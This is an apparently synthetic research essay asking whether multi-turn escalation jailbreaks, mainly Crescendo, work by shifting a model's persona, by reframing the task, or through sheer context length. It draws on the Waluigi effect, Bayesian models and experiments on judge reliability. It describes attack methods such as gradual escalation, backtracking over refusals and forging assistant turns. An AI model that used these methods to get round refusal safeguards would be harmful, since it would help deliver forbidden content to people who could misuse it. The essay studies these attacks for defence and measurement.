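# Do multi-turn escalation attacks show a ratcheting shift of persona in language models?

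## Refusals, personas and attacks that escalate over several turns

Companies train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for making a weapon. An escalation attack gets around these refusals over several turns of conversation. The attacker starts with harmless requests and moves in small steps towards the forbidden one, until the model gives an answer it would have withheld if asked directly. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) documents a case in which ChatGPT and Google's Gemini Ultra both rejected a direct request and then fulfilled it at the end of a gradual sequence.

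Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer has trained a model never to reveal how a certain detective novel ends. If a user asks who the murderer is, the model declines. Another user asks about the setting, then the suspects, then the holes in their alibis, and finally asks for a short essay on how the last chapter deals with those alibis. The model writes the essay and names the murderer in it.

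Researchers disagree about what changed between the refusal and the essay. One possibility is that the model, having already disclosed a lot, has shifted from the persona of a discreet assistant to one that discloses freely. Another is that its persona is the same, but the request now looks like literary criticism. A third is that the conversation has grown long, and refusals weaken in long conversations regardless of topic. A stronger form of the first explanation is that the shift works like a ratchet, so the model moves away from its default persona more easily than it moves back.

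### What carries over from one turn to the next

A chat model keeps no record of the conversation it is in. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, don't change while people use it. Before each reply, the software around the model gives it the whole conversation so far, and the model computes the reply from that text. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless" and tells developers to append the model's last output to the next input. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, can also store the history on their own servers so that developers don't have to resend it. The model still processes the old text, and OpenAI bills all of it as input again at every turn.

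The model receives its own earlier answers as input, along with the user's messages. Self-conditioning is the influence of those answers on later ones. It also happens within a single reply, because the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, including the tokens it has just generated. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers can write "assistant" turns that Claude never produced and send them as history, which makes it easier to study how a model's past answers affect its later ones.

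The context window is the maximum number of tokens that one request can hold, counting the input, the reply and any reasoning the model writes before replying. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives sizes of 200,000 tokens and, for some models, a million. A handful of turns takes up very little of that.

A model does not always reread the whole conversation. When a conversation nears the context limit, the software may replace its early parts with a summary. Systems also differ in whether they keep the reasoning a model wrote before its earlier replies. Some drop it from the history, but on newer Claude models, as Anthropic explains in *Preserved thinking*, it can stay in context if the developer sends it back. The model's past reasoning can then influence its later replies, along with its past answers.

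### Refusal training and jailbreaks

Developers first pre-train a chat model to predict an enormous body of text, then post-train it to shape how it answers people. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, list the usual post-training methods: fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and training against a written specification of good behaviour. In refusal training, the part of post-training that concerns harmful requests, developers reinforce the answers they want, including refusals, and make harmful answers less likely.

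The model has a strong tendency to refuse forbidden requests, giving refusal a high probability in most contexts but not in all. Many companies add a separate filter that checks the text after the model has written it. In some of Russinovich and Salem's tests, the model complied and its output then triggered such a filter. They counted these cases as successful attacks, which is right if the question is how the model's behaviour changed.

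A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request that its training should make it refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. An attack transforms a plain harmful request, P, into a new prompt, P′, for example by adding text. The model returns a response R to P′, and a judge decides whether R satisfies the original P.

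A single-turn attack puts all of P′ in one message, while a multi-turn attack spreads it over several, so that P′ is in effect the whole conversation up to and including the last request. The model receives the history afresh each turn, so in both cases the input for the final answer is one stretch of text. In a multi-turn attack, however, the model wrote part of that text itself.

### How researchers score an attack

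Attack studies produce far more responses than people can read, so researchers usually have a judge model score them. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, distinguishes safety classifiers trained for the task from general chat models prompted to grade. Most judges give a yes-or-no verdict, though the underlying scale is finer. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judge models, human labellers scored answers from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance without reservations). A score of 3 meant partial compliance (some relevant information with heavy caveats or missing pieces), and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

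Where that line falls matters for escalation attacks. The model's early answers are often partial compliance, which goes some way towards the forbidden request without fulfilling it, and a yes-or-no verdict on the last answer doesn't show how the model got there. The labellers also scored willingness and ignored accuracy, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted as harmful. That would be a problem for estimating real-world danger, but willingness is the right measure for a question about the model's character.

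Automated judges make many mistakes, and the mistakes differ from judge to judge. Gao's classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. When three chat-model judges flagged an answer, they were right 81% to 94% of the time, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. Gao also put harmful text inside innocent framing without changing the text, which flipped the chat models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases. An answer at the end of a gradual conversation may well already have that sort of framing.

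The results of the audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* look even worse. Labellers reviewed 6,642 answers that a first judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with it on 1,437. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. The title slightly overstates the result, because people labelled only answers the first judge had flagged. The sample therefore leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, and it can't show how many successful attacks the first judge missed. It also covers only single-turn attacks. Still, the audit is good reason to distrust success rates that no human has checked.

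The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals for which a judge rules that the model produced the forbidden content. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that studies differ on when a goal counts as met. Some score a single answer per goal, while others count the goal as met if any one of many tries worked. With a 1% chance per try, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, on 160 requests from another group's earlier comparison, which had reported a 31% success rate with one try per request and no jailbreak. When they made each request 50 times, again with no jailbreak, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Some of the requests were also hardly harmful. If a model would have granted a request asked directly, its compliance can't be attributed to escalation.

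Judge error can also create a difference where none exists. Call the true success probability α, the judge's rate of correct alarms TPR (true-positive rate) and its rate of false alarms FPR (false-positive rate). The expected score is then

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Two systems that both truly fail half the time can get different attack success rates (ASRs) from a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge catches 76% of the harmful answers from the first and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, the ASR is 46%. If the figures for the second are 90% and 30%, it is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues use these totals to warn against comparing models by ASR. The same problem can arise when comparing one model with and without a history of milder requests, because the answers in the two conditions differ in style and the judge may err differently on them.

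Even a perfectly measured attack success rate (ASR) would not show why an attack works. Suppose a request succeeds 5% of the time in a new conversation and 60% of the time after escalation. The history clearly matters, but a change in the model's persona, a change in how it interprets the request, and the length of the conversation could each explain the increase.

### The assistant as a character

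The idea that a model might change character rests on the view that pre-training on novels, interviews and forum threads teaches it to predict what many kinds of speaker would say next. A persona is the character whose behaviour the model is producing at a given moment. Post-training makes the helpful and harmless assistant the default persona. On this view, refusing is something the assistant character does, and a model producing a different character's lines may not refuse.

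Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a user can lead a model into a character its designers never intended, because the text that sets up the character at the start is short and every further turn can extend or overwrite it. They also argue that the model doesn't settle on one character but keeps a range of possible characters, which the conversation narrows. They compare this to a chatbot playing twenty questions. When the chatbot is the one thinking of an object, it doesn't pick one at the start, but gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well.

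Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, think post-training leaves a range of possible versions of the assistant, some more probable than others, rather than a single fixed one. The conversation then shifts those probabilities further. They apply this to many-shot jailbreaks, which fill the context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. In their account, the examples amount to overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies. Lu and colleagues, who measured personas in the internal activity of three open models, likewise concluded that post-training only loosely tethers a model to its default persona.

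Marks and colleagues acknowledge that how much the account explains is unsettled. Almost any lapse can be described afterwards as the model playing a character who lapses, so the account needs a prediction that its rivals do not share. Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) offers one, which is that a model that has lapsed should be hard to bring back to good behaviour. It argues that a lapse is strong evidence that the character is bad, while good behaviour is only weak evidence against this, because a bad character could be pretending.

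### Escalation attacks as natural experiments

Escalation attacks come close to a natural experiment, in which one factor varies and the rest stay fixed without researchers arranging it. The model has the same weights when it refuses the direct request and when it later grants a nearly identical one. Only text carries over between turns, so the cause must lie in the conversation, apart from random variation in sampling, which repeated runs can average out.

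The last request in an escalation usually relies on earlier turns and sounds milder than the blunt request. In the detective example, asking for an essay on alibis is milder than asking for the murderer's name, and some models might have written the essay with no history at all. The history also changes several things at once. It adds the user's harmless questions, the model's partly compliant answers and a few thousand tokens, all in a particular order. An attacker has no reason to vary these one at a time.

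Attackers also select conversation histories that work. Russinovich and Salem's automated tool bases each message on the model's previous reply and changes course or backtracks when the model refuses. Successful conversations are therefore full of compliance, partly because the tool steered away from refusals. If early compliance is correlated with later compliance in these transcripts, the early answers may have caused the later ones, or the model may have been lenient on that topic all along. Russinovich and Salem liken the effect to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which people who have granted a small request more readily grant a large one. The comparison is plausible, but a high attack success rate cannot confirm it.

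The most serious gap in the evidence on whether there is a ratchet is that attacks stop once they succeed. The attacker has no reason to withdraw the earlier requests, or to return to ordinary topics and then repeat the blunt request, so the transcripts don't show whether the model would go back to refusing.

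## Three explanations of why escalation works, and what each predicts

Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* predicts that once a model's persona has shifted, it is hard to shift back.

### The Waluigi argument

The name refers to Waluigi, the shifty counterpart of Nintendo's hero Luigi. Nardo imagines a chatbot whose prompt shows it condemning croissants. A model trained on many novels will treat two kinds of character as plausible here, one who really hates croissants and one who secretly loves them, perhaps hiding it from a tyrannical regime. The model's prediction of the next words is a weighted mixture of what the two would say.

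Both characters condemn croissants, so one more condemnation does little to tell them apart. A declaration of love for croissants distinguishes them at once, because the sincere character would hardly ever make it. Nardo makes the same point about manners: "Polite people are always polite; rude people are sometimes rude and sometimes polite."

The pretender must have some weight at the start, and Nardo gives several reasons to expect that it does. Texts that state a rule often go on to describe someone breaking it, so a forum rule against discussing a topic suggests that people there discuss it. Once a text has described a character in detail, specifying the opposite character takes very little extra information. Fiction also tends to pair heroes with villains.

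*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a follow-up post from September 2023, distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. The Waluigi effect is the claim that training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit. The Waluigi Collapse Conjecture, as the post calls it, is the claim that bad characters are attractor states, which a conversation falls into and does not leave. Either could be true without the other. For example, a model might be easy to push into bad behaviour and just as easy to pull out of it. A ratchet in escalation attacks would be evidence for something like the conjecture, but a high attack success rate (ASR) alone would not.

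### One lapse against sixteen good turns

Call a turn a lapse if the model does something its assistant persona would not do. Suppose that at the start of a conversation the model gives 1% weight to a bad character, which lapses on 30% of its turns, and 99% to a good one, which lapses on 0.1%. A lapse is then 300 times likelier to come from the bad character. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by that ratio:

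1/99 × 300 ≈ 3.03,

which is a probability of about 75%. A single lapse has taken the bad character from 1% to 75%.

Good turns shift the odds back toward the good character, but weakly. The bad character behaves well on 70% of its turns and the good one on 99.9%, so each good turn multiplies the odds of the bad character by about 0.7. Cancelling a factor of 300 takes about 16 good turns, since 0.7^16 ≈ 1/300, though the odds are about even again after three.

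Nardo connects this asymmetry to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence, on average, a sample from one distribution provides against another. With the figures above, each turn from a bad character provides an average of 1.46 nats (natural-logarithm units) of evidence that it is bad, while each turn from a good character provides an average of 0.35 nats of evidence that it is good. Evidence therefore accumulates about four times as fast when the character is bad.

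These numbers are invented, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If the bad character behaves well on 95% of its turns and a lapse is still 300 times more likely from it, undoing one lapse takes about 110 good turns. If it behaves well on only half of its turns, about eight good turns are enough. Training can also change the ratio of 300. If developers train a model on many conversations in which the assistant slips and then corrects itself, a lapse might be only 10 times more likely from the bad character, and would raise that character's weight from 1% to about 9%.

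The shift described so far is slow to reverse, but it does reverse. It would be absorbing only if the good character had no chance at all of lapsing, because a single lapse would then cut its weight to exactly zero, and no number of good turns could raise it again. Nardo describes the good character as vanishing permanently in this way. This can't be literally true, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

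Even a model that was certain it was playing the bad character would still behave well on 70% of its turns, so certainty alone would not make the change in behaviour permanent. For a transcript to show an absorbing flip, the bad character must also stop pretending once it has been exposed. A commenter on Nardo's post stated this assumption, reasoning that an exposed pretender has no reason to keep up the act. If only this second assumption holds, about a quarter of the conversations in the example still recover, because in those the lapse came from the good character.

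Nardo's evidence for the conjecture was a collection of conversations from early 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, turned rude or rebellious. Nardo never saw it turn polite again. This evidence is weak because people chose the conversations for the chatbot's bad behavior, and a user who is being insulted may leave before finding out whether the insults stop. One commenter who had never seen a quick collapse suspected the published examples were cherry-picked.

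### Does a model drift when it talks to itself?

Nardo also argued that a long enough conversation must end in collapse, because each step carries some chance of falling into the bad character and the fall is permanent. Commenters under the post pointed out the mistake in this argument. Each step without a lapse is evidence for the good character, so the chance of a future lapse keeps shrinking.

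One commenter gave a toy example. A good character always says A, a bad one says A or B with equal probability, and the model starts with half its weight on each. Every A doubles the odds in favour of the good character. As the model says more, the probability that a B has appeared approaches 50%, the bad character's starting weight, rather than 100%.

The same thing happens in the 1% example. On about one turn in 250 the model lapses, and the weight of the bad character jumps from 1% to 75%. On all other turns it falls from 1% to about 0.7%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs, is still 1%. The average stays at the starting weight for any ideal predictor that samples from its own mixture, because if the weight were going to rise on average, it should already be higher.

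Other commenters defended the conclusion by pointing to limited memory. A model whose context holds only the last ten turns can never have more than ten turns of evidence for the good character. In the toy example, the weight of the bad character then never drops below 1 in 1,025, so the model will eventually collapse if the conversation goes on long enough. This is correct, but it has little to do with escalation attacks, which last a handful of turns in context windows that hold hundreds of thousands of tokens. Nardo accepted in the comments that collapse isn't inevitable, and noted that models can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

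Real models are not ideal predictors, and Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether they drift. They showed models simulated coin flips, had them continue the sequence, and checked whether the average of the continuations moved away from where it began. When models saw 50 flips and generated 25 more, most stayed within the range expected of an ideal Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Departures were more common when models generated 100 flips. For numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 departed clearly even over short runs.

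So a model that takes its own output as input can drift. But Falck and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier, and their coin-flip sequences involved no characters. Their results give no reason to think that the drift would favour bad behaviour.

### Why the objection does not cover an attacker

The no-drift result is an average over text that the model itself would write, but an attacker writes their own messages. They can choose messages that are much more likely in a conversation with a bad character than with a good one, and so supply as much evidence for the bad character as needed.

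Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, worked this out mathematically, citing Nardo's picture of a mixture of personas as one inspiration. They write the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P− and a well-behaved part P+:

P = α × P− + (1 − α) × P+.

Their first theorem states that if α is above zero, some prompt brings the model's behaviour as close as one likes to that of the ill-behaved part. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

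(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

Here β is a lower bound on the average evidence that each sentence of ill-behaved text provides against the well-behaved part, and ε is how far from fully ill-behaved the result may be. Since α appears only inside a logarithm, making the bad part rarer through training has little effect. Making it a million times rarer adds 13.8/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at about 20 for a Llama 2 chat model, using a copy they had trained to be disagreeable as a stand-in for the bad part. At that value, the million-fold reduction would add less than one sentence.

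Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times smaller in the model before its chat training. They suggest that this training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would partly offset the gain. The suggested effect resembles the Waluigi effect, but they leave it as a conjecture and measured only a stand-in for the bad part.

Conversation makes the attacker's job harder, because the model's early replies most likely come from its well-behaved part and stay in the context as evidence for that part. Wolf and colleagues give the example of a model that declines to make a racist statement and is then more careful for the rest of the conversation because its refusal is still in the context. In their theorem for conversations, the amount of text that guarantees success grows in proportion to how much the model has written. On this account,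 an attacker who starts with harmless requests benefits just by avoiding refusals.

The no-drift result still constrains the persona account. After any user message, an ideal predictor's own reply does not change the persona weights on average, so an attacker has to shift them through the messages or by selecting among the replies. Russinovich and Salem's tool selects among replies when it backtracks after a refusal, because this removes the refusal from the history and keeps the compliant answers. Writing false answers into the assistant's turns has the same effect more directly.

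It is less clear how much a user's message should count as evidence about the assistant. A rude question is mainly evidence about the person asking. It is evidence about the assistant's character only indirectly, to the extent that certain conversations tend to happen with certain kinds of assistant. The theorem avoids this difficulty because its prompts consist of text that the ill-behaved part would write, unlike an attacker's harmless opening questions.

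### Task framing

Nardo prefers to think of a jailbreak as bringing forward a bad character that was there from the start, and warns against thinking of it as tricking a well-behaved character into behaving badly. The view Nardo rejects, task framing, is a serious rival. It holds that the model plays the same careful assistant throughout, and that the conversation changes the model's estimate of what the user wants and whether the request is legitimate.

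The right answer to many requests depends on the setting. A librarian who would not tell a stranger how a detective novel ends might well discuss the ending with a student who has spent half an hour asking about its structure. The half hour is real evidence about the student's purpose, and the librarian's character is the same in both cases. If the student was lying, the librarian has misjudged the student, but we would not say that the librarian's character had changed. The Bayesian arithmetic is the same as before, but the inference is about the user's purpose instead of the assistant's character.

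*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, describes the earlier turns of an escalation as reshaping the context in which the model evaluates the final request. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that breaks such attacks into components, describes two possibilities. By the time the request becomes explicit, the model may have accepted part of the framing or produced material that makes refusal less likely. The second possibility is self-conditioning, which fits the persona account at least as well as the context account.

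The persona account's own evidence about framing also weakens it. *The Persona Selection Model* discusses experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in unrelated areas. When researchers changed the training prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, this effect disappeared. The paper's explanation is that writing bad code unprompted is evidence of malice, while writing it on request is only evidence of following instructions.

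These were training experiments, but the same reasoning should apply within a conversation. If every request in an escalation looks reasonable, then every answer is something a good assistant might have written, and the likelihood ratio for each is close to 1. The Waluigi argument depends on a lapse, and a well-made escalation may not contain one until the last turn, when the attack has already succeeded. For the persona to shift earlier, the model would have to treat its partial compliance as bad behavior, which would usually mean that the framing had partly failed.

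The two accounts overlap somewhat, since someone could call "an assistant that believes whatever users tell it" a persona and describe every success of framing as a shift towards that persona. But they make different predictions when the user turns to a forbidden topic unrelated to the conversation. A model that has become a bad or reckless character should comply more readily there too, whereas one that has only accepted a story about literary criticism should not, because the story gives it no reason to.

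### Context accumulation

The simplest explanation is that a longer conversation history degrades safety behaviour, regardless of what the turns contain or how the attacker organises them. Li and colleagues call this the accumulation hypothesis. It predicts that an hour of questions about gardening would weaken refusals as much as an hour of careful escalation.

This explanation is plausible. Developers train models to refuse by showing them examples, and if most of those examples are short exchanges, the tendency to refuse may be strongest there. A request that arrives after thirty turns would look unlike most of the training examples. As the conversation grows, any instructions at its start also become a smaller and more distant part of the text the model is responding to. This explanation doesn't require the model to adopt a bad character or misjudge the user.

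A longer conversation also gives the attacker more attempts, which raises the chance of at least one success even if the earlier turns have no effect on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this increase when they repeated plain requests. A fair test has to match the number of requests as well as the number of tokens.

Li and colleagues point out that earlier studies can't separate these factors, because methods that arrange the conversation more carefully also produce longer conversations and more queries. They compare the accumulation hypothesis with what they call the organisation hypothesis, which attributes success to how the attacker arranges intent across turns, with the amount of context held fixed. Persona shift and task framing both fall under the organisation hypothesis, so an experiment could refute accumulation completely without showing which of them is right.

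### A two-state model

A simple model makes the difference between an ordinary shift and a ratchet precise. Let a conversation be in one of two states at each turn, with the model either in its assistant persona or flipped out of it. Let a be the chance per turn of leaving the assistant persona and r the chance per turn of returning to it. If p(n) is the share of conversations in the flipped state after n turns, then

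p(n+1) = p(n) × (1 − r) + (1 − p(n)) × a.

The flipped conversations that don't return stay flipped, and some of the others join them. Starting from p(0) = 0, the solution is

p(n) = a/(a + r) × (1 − (1 − a − r)^n).

In the long run, the share of flipped conversations settles at a/(a + r), where a is the chance per turn of leaving the assistant persona and r is the chance per turn of returning to it. A ratchet means r is smaller than a, and an absorbing flip means r is zero. With a = 0.1, 65% of conversations are flipped after ten turns if r = 0, and 25% if r = 0.3.

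Unfortunately, a researcher who has only an ASR can't read r off it. The table gives the shares for four combinations of rates.

| Leaving rate a | Return rate r | Flipped at turn 10 | Flipped at turn 30 | Flipped at least once by turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 65% | 96% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 60% | 82% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% | 25% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 65% | 67% | 89% |

After ten turns, an absorbing flip with a = 0.1 produces about the same share of flipped conversations as a flip with a = 0.2 that reverses fairly often. The difference only shows later, as the share keeps climbing towards 100% in the first case and levels off at two thirds in the second. A very low return rate is also hard to distinguish from zero, because the difference between 65% and 60% is within the noise of a study with a hundred conversations.

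The last column describes how researchers usually score attacks. Li and colleagues, for example, count an attack as successful if it reaches the judge's threshold at any turn within the limit. The share of successes is then 1 − (1 − a)^n, which doesn't depend on r, so two models with the same a get the same ASR even if one returns to refusing immediately and the other never does. Measuring r requires continuing conversations after the model has complied and counting how often it returns to refusing, as experiments on hysteresis try to do.

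The model is crude. It gives every turn the same leaving rate, though escalation presumably raises that rate. It also has no memory beyond the current state, whereas in the Waluigi calculation a second lapse slows recovery further. Nor does it identify what has flipped, which could just as well be an accepted framing as the persona. A framing might also be sticky if nothing in the later turns contradicts it, so a low return rate would establish that there is a ratchet, but not that it is in the persona.

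### The selection trap

In attack transcripts, early compliance may be correlated with later compliance only because the model was lenient on that topic from the start. A small calculation shows how strong this correlation can be.

Suppose that half of all conversations are about topics on which the model complies with probability 0.9 at every turn, and half are about topics on which it complies with probability 0.1. The model has no memory at all, so its earlier answers have no influence on its later ones. Half of the first turns get compliance. Among the conversations that comply on the first turn, the share that comply on the second is

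(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 82%.

After a first-turn refusal, the model complies on the next turn 18% of the time. The rate rises with repeated compliance, reaching 89% after two compliant turns. This happens only because the early answers sort the conversations by topic, even though it looks as if complying makes the model more likely to comply again. The same pattern appears if the conversations differ in how politely the user writes, or in which version of the model answered.

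The trap is especially awkward for the Waluigi argument because its arithmetic has the same form. In both cases there are two types with fixed rates of behaviour, and an early answer reveals which type is present. In the trap, the topic settles the type before the first turn, whereas on the persona account the type stays open until the model answers, and the answer settles it by staying in the context.

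A researcher can tell these explanations apart by running the same opening many times. If the topic determines compliance, each topic will have its own steady compliance rate, and replacing a compliant first answer with a refusal will not change the second turn. If the first answer determines what follows, some runs on a single topic will comply and others will refuse, later turns will match the first, and replacing the first answer will change them. Shanahan and colleagues' twenty-questions chatbot behaves in this second way. Only an experiment in which the researcher sets the early answer can show that it affected later ones.

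### What each explanation predicts

Testing whether weaker refusals carry over to an unrelated forbidden topic distinguishes persona shift from task framing, but not from accumulation, which also predicts weaker refusals on every topic. Researchers therefore need a control conversation of the same length on a harmless subject. Adding ordinary turns to bring the model back also makes the conversation longer, so a failure to recover could be due to accumulation as easily as to a ratchet.

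The persona account predicts that the order of turns has a large effect when the model writes new answers and a small one when researchers shuffle a finished transcript and keep its answers. The simple Waluigi calculation multiplies the evidence from each turn, so the same turns in a different order give the same result. In a live conversation, however, a sharp request near the start will probably get a refusal, which then counts as evidence for the assistant persona.

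Whether earlier answers appear in the assistant's turns or are quoted by the user matters mainly on the persona account. Text in the assistant's turns shows how the assistant behaves, even if the model didn't write it, while the same text quoted by the user shows how someone else behaves. On the framing account, the effect depends mostly on the content of the text. Measurements of the model's internal activity might also show a change of persona, but the predictions in the table can be tested from its answers alone.

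| What researchers vary | Persona shift | Task framing | Context accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early compliance, with later requests held fixed | Raises later compliance if the early answer was out of character for the assistant | Raises it only if the early answer makes the next request look more legitimate | No effect at equal length |
| Order of the earlier turns | Large effect when the model answers afresh, small when the answers are fixed | Matters, because shuffled turns stop looking like one coherent piece of work | No effect |
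| Length, by adding neutral turns | Little effect, or a slight pull back towards the assistant | Little effect unless the new turns change the apparent purpose | Compliance rises with length |
| Transfer to an unrelated forbidden topic | Yes | No, unless the framing happens to cover it | Yes, and as much as after a harmless conversation of equal length |
| Recovery within the conversation | Slow, over many good turns; never if the flip is absorbing | Quick once the user drops or contradicts the framing | None while the old text stays in context |
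| Whose answers are in the history | Answers in the assistant's turns count, even forged ones; the same text quoted by the user counts less | The content counts, and its author matters little | No difference at equal length |

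## Crescendo: attacks that build on the model's own answers

Crescendo is among the best-known escalation attacks. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), who all worked at Microsoft, introduced it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, tried it on the leading chatbots of the time, and ran small experiments on why it works. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

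After an acceptable opening question, each message asks the model to extend or rework something it has just written, so the attacker hardly has to mention the forbidden content. In the detective example, the user can ask for an essay on "those alibis" without typing "murderer", because the model's earlier answers already contain the details. A filter that looks for suspicious user messages will therefore find very little.

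In a Crescendo attack, the model itself wrote every answer in its context, unlike in a many-shot jailbreak. If a model's own lapses can shift its persona, Crescendo attacks are a good place to look for that shift.

### What the 2024 tests found

Russinovich and colleagues drew up 15 tasks that the models should refuse, in categories such as illegal activity, self-harm, misinformation and hate speech. They first attacked by hand, trying ten of the tasks on seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with at most four attempts per task. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and model.

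They then automated the attack with Crescendomation, a tool that uses GPT-4 to write the messages. On 50 harmful requests from a public benchmark, an average of 56% of runs succeeded against GPT-4 and 83% against Gemini Pro. If a request counts as met when any one of ten runs succeeds, the figures are 98% and 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues warn about this difference between the two ways of counting.

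GPT-4 also judged the results. It sometimes found that an answer fulfilled the task but did not mark it as a success, so the researchers added a second GPT-4 judge to overturn these verdicts. The second judge mostly corrects successes that were wrongly marked as failures, and it can introduce false successes. The researchers read the highest-scoring answers themselves as a check.

Companies have since replaced these models several times, so the success rates are out of date. The comparisons within the study are still useful, including how many turns the attack needed. For each of the 75 combinations of 15 tasks and five models, Russinovich and colleagues reported the fewest turns in which the tool succeeded. It needed only one turn in 13 combinations and two turns in another 28. In three combinations, it never succeeded.

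A success on the first turn can't depend on the model's earlier answers, because there aren't any. These figures come from the fastest of ten runs, so a typical success took longer. Still, part of the headline rate must reflect something other than escalation, such as tasks the models would have done anyway if asked indirectly.

### How earlier turns change the odds

Russinovich and colleagues studied Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta whose output probabilities they could read directly. They chose a mild task, getting the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word, and approached it in three messages. The first asked a broad question about the subject, the second asked a narrower one, and the third made the request by referring back to the previous answer. They measured the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than with "I", as in "I cannot".

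| Messages already answered | Next message | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Narrower question | 36.2% |
| Broad question | Narrower question | 99.99% |
| Narrower question | Request that refers back | 17.3% |
| Broad and narrower questions | Request that refers back | 99.9% |
| Broad and narrower questions | Request that names the word | Under 1% |

The same request succeeds 17.3% of the time after one exchange and 99.9% of the time after two, so earlier turns can make a very large difference. But the exchange that made the difference was a short history lesson, which by the Waluigi arithmetic should hardly have moved the persona.

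The last row of the table is even harder to explain as a persona shift. The conversation history is the same as in the row above, and only the wording of the request differs. A character that had turned foul-mouthed would presumably swear either way. Context accumulation can't explain the drop either. Task framing can, because naming the word makes it plain what the user wants. A cruder possibility is that refusal training taught this model to react to certain words in the latest message, in which case it may never have inferred the user's purpose.

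I think a defender of the persona account could fairly object that the task was too mild to test it. An assistant can quote a swear word in an essay about swearing without stepping out of character, so the sequence contained no lapse that could have shifted the persona. The experiment also covers only one task and one model, and it scores only the first word of the reply.

Russinovich and colleagues also fed the model's last answer back to it one sentence at a time, measuring after each one how likely the model was to grant the final request. The probability climbed as the answer grew. It still reached 100% when they removed the most influential sentence, so no single sentence was responsible. A reminder in the model's own text that the subject was controversial interrupted the climb.

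This is good evidence of self-conditioning, but it doesn't establish which kind. A reminder in the model's own words could work by showing that the speaker is cautious, which would fit the persona account. It could equally work by marking the topic as sensitive, which would be a framing effect.

In another test, the researchers took the messages from successful attacks on one model and sent them unchanged to another, even when a message referred to an answer the new model had never given. The attacks still worked on most tasks, though less often than attacks written for that model, and they almost never worked on two of the tasks. So the user's messages can often succeed without being adapted to the model's answers, but some tasks require that adaptation.

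### What backtracking does to the evidence

After a refusal, Crescendomation backtracks by removing the refused message from the target's conversation history, though the tool keeps its own record of it. In the manual tests, the researchers usually did the same by editing their message, or by starting a new chat if the interface didn't allow edits.

As a result, a successful transcript looks like steady progress even if there was none. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of refusing each message, whatever came before. It would answer all of the first five messages in only about 1% of conversations (0.4^5). If the attacker can delete a refused message and retry, up to ten times in all, 78% of conversations reach a fifth answer. Their transcripts show five answers in a row, although the chance of refusal never changed.

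The messages are selected in the same way, because the tool keeps rewording them until the model accepts one. The finished transcript will therefore show a polite conversation in which every request seems reasonable. It would look much the same if a shift in persona had made the model more willing to comply, so a reader could be wrong to conclude that framing alone explains the attack's success.

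The deleted branches are the most useful part of the record for telling these cases apart. In the example above, a full log would show a steady 60% refusal rate. If early compliance made the model more willing to comply later, the refusal rate would fall during the conversation, at least for requests of similar severity. Russinovich and colleagues found that Llama 2 and Claude 3 refused more than the other models on most tasks, but they report total refusals for each model and task, which can't show whether refusals became rarer within a conversation.

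Backtracking changes the model's behaviour as well as the conversation record. Wolf and colleagues suggested that a refusal left in the context could make the next refusal more likely. Russinovich and colleagues collected some evidence on this from GPT-4 by varying how much backtracking the tool could do. One misinformation task succeeded every time without backtracking, while a hate-speech task was hard without it. Doubling the tool's turns only partly made up for the lack of backtracking.

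The result suggests that refusals left in the context restrain the model, because if a refusal only wasted a turn, extra turns should have made up for more of it. The evidence is weak, since each task had only a few runs and the tool wrote different messages in each condition. A cleaner test would keep the messages fixed and vary only the refusal. Even if refusals do restrain the model, that wouldn't favour one explanation, since a refusal could remind the model either that it is a careful assistant or that the user has been asking for something forbidden.

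### Looking inside the model

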